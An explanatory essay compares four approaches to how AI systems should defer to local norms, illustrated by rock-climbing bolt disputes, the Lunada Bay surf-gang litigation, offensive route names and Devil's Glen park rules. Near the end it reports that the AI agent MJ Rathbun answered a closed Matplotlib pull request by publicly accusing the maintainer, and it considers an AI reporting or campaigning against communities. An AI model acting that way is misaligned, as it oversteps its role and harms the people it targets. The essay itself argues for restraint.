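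Leibo and colleagues consider the axiom optional, just as geometry can be consistent with or without Euclid's parallel postulate. They reject it because many moral disagreements persist despite more education, better information and longer reflection. They also worry that an AI built around one correct ethics would treat everyone who disagreed as mistaken, and could become coercive. In their view, societies hold together through courts, conventions and habits of compromise, which let people cooperate without sharing values.

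Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles for what they call the appropriateness framework, in which an AI succeeds by behaving appropriately in each setting. Contextual grounding gives an AI information about where it is and whom it is dealing with. Community customisation lets each community shape the norms of the AI systems it uses. Continual adaptation means that a system keeps learning from approval and criticism. Polycentric governance divides decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single body controls them all.

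An AI also has reason to defer because people often follow useful customs without being able to explain why they work. Many climbers, for example, stay off sandstone after rain because the rock can remain weak after its surface has dried. An assistant that followed only the rules it could justify might tell a visitor to climb, and she could break a hold that climbers had used for decades. But customs that nobody can explain may also be useless or harmful, and locals know more about how their rock behaves than about how their rules affect people they never meet.

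A community may also have a right to run its own practice, even if it does so badly. At a climbing area, for example, the regulars climb the routes, accept the risks and maintain the bolts, and the rules are part of what makes a climb worthwhile to them. An AI has a particular reason to respect this right because its influence can reach much further than that of a local arguing against a custom at one cliff. If an assistant applied its own taste everywhere, it could make thousands of cliffs more alike.

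A community's right to set its own norms covers only matters that are its to decide. A chess club can forbid talking in its own room but not in the street outside. Climbers rarely own the cliff and surfers never own the sea, so they usually can't claim the same authority over those places.

### Rival ways to treat a norm

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) bases alignment on what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain fairly. Real bargaining is slow, so people rely on shortcuts such as norms, which reflect agreements that people have reached or would reach. An AI should normally follow the norm, but think harder when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high.

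They express this as a choice between methods, such as applying a rule, simulating a negotiation or asking the people concerned. The AI picks the method with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*,

where Δ*u*₁ is how much the first person gains compared with not cooperating, and so on for all *n* people, and *C* is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains means that an arrangement scores zero if it leaves anyone with no gain at all.

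Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If every affected neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, an AI that understood the purpose of the ban would allow an exception. They also tested four models on 240 invented cases involving AI agents. In half, the agent had to break a familiar rule to benefit everyone. Models told to apply rules often got these wrong, while models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote much longer answers. Models told to choose a method first fell in between on both accuracy and length. Because the researchers set the correct answers by the contractualist standard, the test shows that models can reason this way when asked, but doesn't establish whether they should.

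*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which record why people hold a norm and how it relates to other things they care about. An AI could then ask what the norm is for. In one method the paper describes, an interviewer asks people what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice, which helps separate their reasons from slogans. Participants then judge which considerations are wiser in a given situation. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. According to the paper, work on thick values is still mostly theoretical.

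Universalists hold that some standards, such as a ban on torture, bind every community whether or not it accepts them. Disagreement doesn't refute this view, because people once disagreed about slavery too. The argument that reasoning won't lead everyone to the same values doesn't refute it either, since a standard could bind people who would never be persuaded of it. Leibo and colleagues reject one source of support for universalism, Elliot Turiel's research from the 1980s, which treated concern for harm and equality as a universal part of moral development. They think later evidence from other cultures has rebutted it. They still accept that societies need widely held prohibitions on extreme acts such as war crimes, but they defend these as practical protections for pluralism, whereas a universalist would say the acts are wrong even where banning them protects nothing.

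The table applies each approach to the regulars' rule against extra bolts.

| Approach | Main question | Advice to the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | What do people with authority here accept? | Leave the gap, unless a wider rule overrides theirs |
| Resource-rational contractualism | What would everyone affected agree to? | Leave the gap, but ask again if a rockfall makes the route much more dangerous |
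| Thick values | What is the rule for? | Leave the gap if the rule protects the route's challenge; a bolt used only for the descent might be fine |
| Universalism | Does the rule break a standard that binds everyone? | Leave the gap, because she can choose another route, but know how dangerous it is |

All four approaches support leaving the gap, so an assistant can answer her without deciding which one is right. The approaches differ more when a norm harms someone.

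### Harm to members, harm to outsiders, and the law

Whether an AI should defer to a local norm depends partly on who bears the harm. An experienced climber who chooses a frightening route accepts the danger, and she can walk away. But community members don't always consent to the risks they take. A beginner may follow friends up the same route without understanding the danger. Outsiders have a stronger complaint because they usually had no part in making the norm and may be unable to avoid it.

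Illegality is a separate matter from harm. A climber who places a harmless bolt without a required permit breaks the law, but giving a route a cruel name may be legal.

| Norm or practice | Harm to members | Harm to outsiders | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra bolts on a frightening route | Serious, but mostly chosen | Little | Depends on the land manager |
| Locals only at a public beach | Falls on locals who object | Serious | Assault and vandalism are crimes |
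| Keeping a slur in a route's name | Falls on climbers it insults | Falls on anyone else it insults | Usually legal in the United States |
| Climbing on a cliff with rare species | Little | Falls on wildlife and people who value it | Depends on the park |

### Lunada Bay

Lunada Bay is a surf break in Palos Verdes Estates, a wealthy city near Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A surf gang at Lunada Bay harassed outsiders for decades* (2024), a group known as the Bay Boys tried for six decades to control it by slashing tyres, throwing rocks and harassing people in the water. Lawyers for the outsiders identified at least 85 people the group allowed to surf there.

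The locals often said they were protecting the bay. One told the newspaper in 1995 that they had kept driftwood on the beach instead of fried-chicken boxes, and that the place would be "packed with lowriders" if it were opened up. In 2014 a local in blackface told a native Hawaiian surfer that he didn't pay enough taxes to be there. John MacHarg, a resident who was born in the area and surfs there, opposed the group's methods.

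Two surfers and a nonprofit sued the city and alleged members of the group in 2016. The surfers argued that organised harassment counted as "development" on the coast, which requires a permit under California's Coastal Act. A trial judge disagreed, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Spencer v. City of Palos Verdes Estates* (2023). The Act defines development to include a change in access to water, and the court reasoned that harassment could restrict access as much as a physical barrier. It compared the alleged conduct to "an informal band of self-appointed, violent security guards". The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so it did not decide what had happened. The Daily Journal's *Supreme Court won't hear challenge to municipal liability* (2023) reported that the state's Supreme Court declined to review the ruling.

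The city settled in September 2024 without admitting the claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Bay Boys surf gang allegedly blocked access to Lunada Bay* (2024) reports that the city agreed to put up signs saying the beach is open, train its staff in coastal access law and report every allegation of bullying to the state's Coastal Commission. It could be fined up to $15,000 a day for breaking the agreement. Most of the twelve alleged members had settled separately, agreeing to stay away for a year, pay $35,000 to $90,000, or do some combination of the two.

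An assistant would have struggled to learn this norm by asking the people said to enforce it. The Daily Journal's *Palos Verdes Estates settlement with surfers looks like a done deal* reports that men who had settled denied in court that they enforced any unwritten rules. Public statements were no better a guide. After an earlier lawsuit in 1995, the city agreed to proclaim the beach open to everyone. But a few weeks after the 2024 settlement, a Black surfer told the Los Angeles Times that locals still abused outsiders and steered them towards the rocks, though the worst violence had faded in recent years.

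Suppose a surfer from another city asks an assistant whether she can surf at Lunada Bay. The assistant should tell her that the beach is public and that outsiders have reported harassment. If it said only that the bay is "locals only", it would accurately describe what some locals want, but it would also help them keep outsiders away.

None of the four approaches supports the violence, but two of them reach that result only if applied carefully. Leibo and colleagues want AI to help prevent conflict. An assistant that judged success by how little conflict there was at the beach would advise the surfer to go elsewhere, because outsiders who stay away cause none. Leibo and colleagues could reply that community norms must respect "broader societal constraints", and that they distribute authority partly to stop one group from dominating. The case supports that reply, because a state law and a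 state commission put pressure on a city whose critics accused it of protecting the locals. Their principles give less guidance about what those constraints should be when the wider society is also divided.

For contractualists, the result depends on where bargaining starts. In an invented example, a crowded free-for-all is worth 3 to the locals and 2 to outsiders, taking turns is worth 6 and 5, and a locals-only bay is worth 9 and 0. Both groups gain 3 if they move from the free-for-all to taking turns. But if the locals already control the bay, they would lose 3 by taking turns, so they would refuse. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which rules out control by force as a starting point. An AI that took the current situation as its baseline would reward any intimidation that produced it.

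The thick-values approach would help the assistant find parts of the local code worth keeping. If the code's purpose is to keep the bay clean and uncrowded, a visitor can serve it without living nearby, by taking her litter home, waiting her turn and not cutting in on another surfer's wave. A universalist rules out violence more directly, but would still need local knowledge to advise her how to behave in the water.

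### Offensive route names

The first person to climb a route traditionally names it, and some climbers chose racist or sexist names. In 2020, many American climbers campaigned to change them. The online guide Mountain Project let users flag discriminatory names, and the American Alpine Club began working with publishers on guidelines for route names. Some climbers objected that renaming routes erased history or overrode the first climber's choice, and others disagreed about which names were offensive.

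A name is much easier to change than a drilled hole, and a guidebook can note the old name so that climbers and rescuers can still identify the route. Renaming therefore causes little trouble, but if the name stayed, the people it insults would encounter it whenever they used the guide. A contractualist AI would probably support the change. It would count those people as affected even if none of them had ever climbed at the cliff, perhaps because of names like these.

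Leibo and colleagues would leave more of the decision about an offensive route name to the website, the guidebook publisher and the local climbers, who could reach different decisions. A universalist would object that insulting people for their race is wrong however many climbers are used to it. Asking what a name is for would separate cases that look alike on a list of banned words. For example, a climber may use a reclaimed slur to name her own route, and an assistant that deleted every slur would override the people it was supposed to protect.

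If someone asks for directions to a climbing route with a slur in its name, the assistant can identify the route by its grade and the routes beside it. It doesn't have to repeat the name, or invent a new one and present it as the climbers' choice. But an agent that edited hundreds of names in an online guide would take the decision away from everyone who was still discussing it.

### Devil's Glen

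At Devil's Glen Provincial Park in Ontario, climbers have disagreed with neighbours, ecologists, park staff and sometimes one another. The cliffs hold ancient cedars, rare ferns and bat roosts. A 2013 ecological survey of land since added to the park identified climbing as the main pressure on that land and recommended limiting climbers to the most disturbed areas, where they were unlikely to do more damage.

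In 2023, ten signs telling climbers to keep off certain sections appeared on the cliff at Devil's Glen. Gripped's *"No Rock Climbing" Signs Appear at Popular Ontario Crag* reports that they came without warning. *Tensions climb in Devil's Glen Provincial Park* (Borts-Kuperman, 2026) says they were gone within months, after a backlash from climbers. An assistant relying on a photograph of the cliff would then have seen no evidence of a restriction, although the ecological concerns remained. Borts-Kuperman later read more than 1,000 pages of emails about the dispute. In *Rocky relationships in Devil's Glen Provincial Park* (2026), she describes allegations of threats, racial slurs, felled old-growth cedars and sabotaged climbing routes, and blames the government for ignoring scientists.

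The province formally authorised climbing in 2026. Under Ontario Parks' *Devil's Glen Provincial Park Management Plan* (2026), climbers may use only the areas that the superintendent designates, and climbing is secondary to protecting the cliff. They need permission for new bolts and may not chip the rock or glue on holds. The agency alone decides whether to close a route, based on whether sensitive species are present and whether climbing is harming them or likely to. It may consult climbers about ways to avoid a closure.

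Ontario Parks received 633 comments on the plan and says most supported it. But the Ontario Alliance of Climbers' *ACTION NEEDED* (2025) had told its readers that "we need every climber to act now". The count is therefore good evidence that climbers organised well but a poor measure of public opinion. Climbers didn't all agree. One wrote on the Environmental Registry of Ontario that the easiest and most effective way to protect a place like Devil's Glen was to keep climbing out.

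When a visitor asks where she may climb, the assistant should tell her the designated areas and current closures, whatever the regulars say, because these are matters of law. It's harder to advise a climber who asks whether she should use a legal route above a rare fern.

Leibo and colleagues think that standards of evidence depend on culture as much as other norms do. At Devil's Glen, this could lead an assistant to treat a botanical survey and a climber's impression as two local perspectives. They do allow that better information can resolve some disagreements. It can settle whether climbers are damaging a fern, but not how much damage is acceptable.

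Contractualists face a different difficulty, because ferns and bats can't bargain. Someone has to speak for them, and ecologists, neighbours and climbers would each do it differently. Universalists disagree about whether a species has a claim of its own or matters only because people value it.

Asking what purpose the climbers' own norms serve is more useful here. The plan adopts "leave no trace" as its guiding principle, and many climbers hold it too. If they accept it because they want the cliff to stay as it is, evidence that a route damages rare plants gives them a reason to stay off that route. The assistant could make that argument without appealing to any value that climbers reject.

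### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to act where feasible in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept. It warns against flattening the world's diversity and asks Claude to respect existing institutions and ways of life. But Claude should also keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour and basic values that most people share, such as opposition to torture and exploitation, and a short list of prohibitions applies whatever anyone says.

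OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, puts more weight on who gave an instruction. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. On contentious questions, the model should by default describe the significant views fairly, but it should say plainly when something is a clear moral wrong.

Both documents would allow an assistant to describe the dispute over bolts without taking a side and forbid it from helping someone assault a surfer, but they leave many cases in between unresolved. The regulars at a cliff are usually neither the developer nor the user, so they have no place in the documents' ranking of whose instructions to follow. Neither document explains how to decide who counts as local, or how much weight to give a divided community's custom against a user's lawful request.

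*Full-Stack Alignment* criticises earlier documents of this kind because a written value doesn't determine what to do when it conflicts with another. A model told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's 2026 text, which gives reasons for many of its instructions, but those reasons also need interpreting. For example, respect for existing ways of life could support deferring to the Lunada Bay locals, or to the Californian tradition of open beaches that they ignored.

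### Who may judge a norm unjust?

The four approaches mostly agree about clear cases but disagree about who should decide the rest. Leibo and colleagues would rely on overlapping institutions, such as a site's moderators, a land agency and the courts. This restrains an AI that is confidently wrong, but people those institutions neglect may wait a long time for a remedy. Outsiders first sued over Lunada Bay in 1995, and the city signed its agreement 29 years later.

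Contractualism gives the AI more room to judge for itself, because the AI can estimate what people would agree to without asking them. At the visitor's cliff, an assistant might conclude that the first ascensionist would accept a bolt if he thought it through. But he is alive and has refused. A simulated agreement is most useful when the person can't be reached, and it shouldn't replace an answer they have given. Levine and colleagues include real negotiation among their methods and consider it especially important in new situations that affect many people.

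Under the thick-values approach, the people who hold a norm judge it by their own reasons. This works well at Devil's Glen, where climbers already care about the cliff, and less well at Lunada Bay, where some locals' reasons were part of the problem. Universalists let anyone judge, including the people the norm excludes. An AI could judge too, but applying a universal standard wouldn't make its judgment of a particular custom reliable.

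These positions also leave open what an AI should do after it decides not to follow a norm. It could decline to help, explain why, report the people involved or campaign against them. Each step affects more people than the last and requires more confidence. When a Matplotlib maintainer closed a pull request from the AI agent MJ Rathbun, the agent thought it was opposing an unjust rule and went straight to publicly accusing the maintainer.

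An AI may have reason to do more than refuse. If harassment continues because officials look away, an assistant that only declines to take part changes nothing for the people on the beach. But an AI isn't a member of the community and doesn't bear the consequences if it has misunderstood. The same error could also lead it to campaign against hundreds of communities at once. Both companies favour restraint in their documents. Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to aim mainly at not taking part, rather than at steering the outcome, and OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality.

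An AI that doesn't challenge a norm on its own initiative can still help people who want to oppose it. If the surfer asks for help with a complaint to the Coastal Commission, the assistant can explain the law, organise her evidence and draft the letter. A local who wants stricter limits on crowding can get the same help with a proposal to the city. But if he asks for a list of outsiders' number plates so that his friends can recognise their cars, the assistant should refuse.
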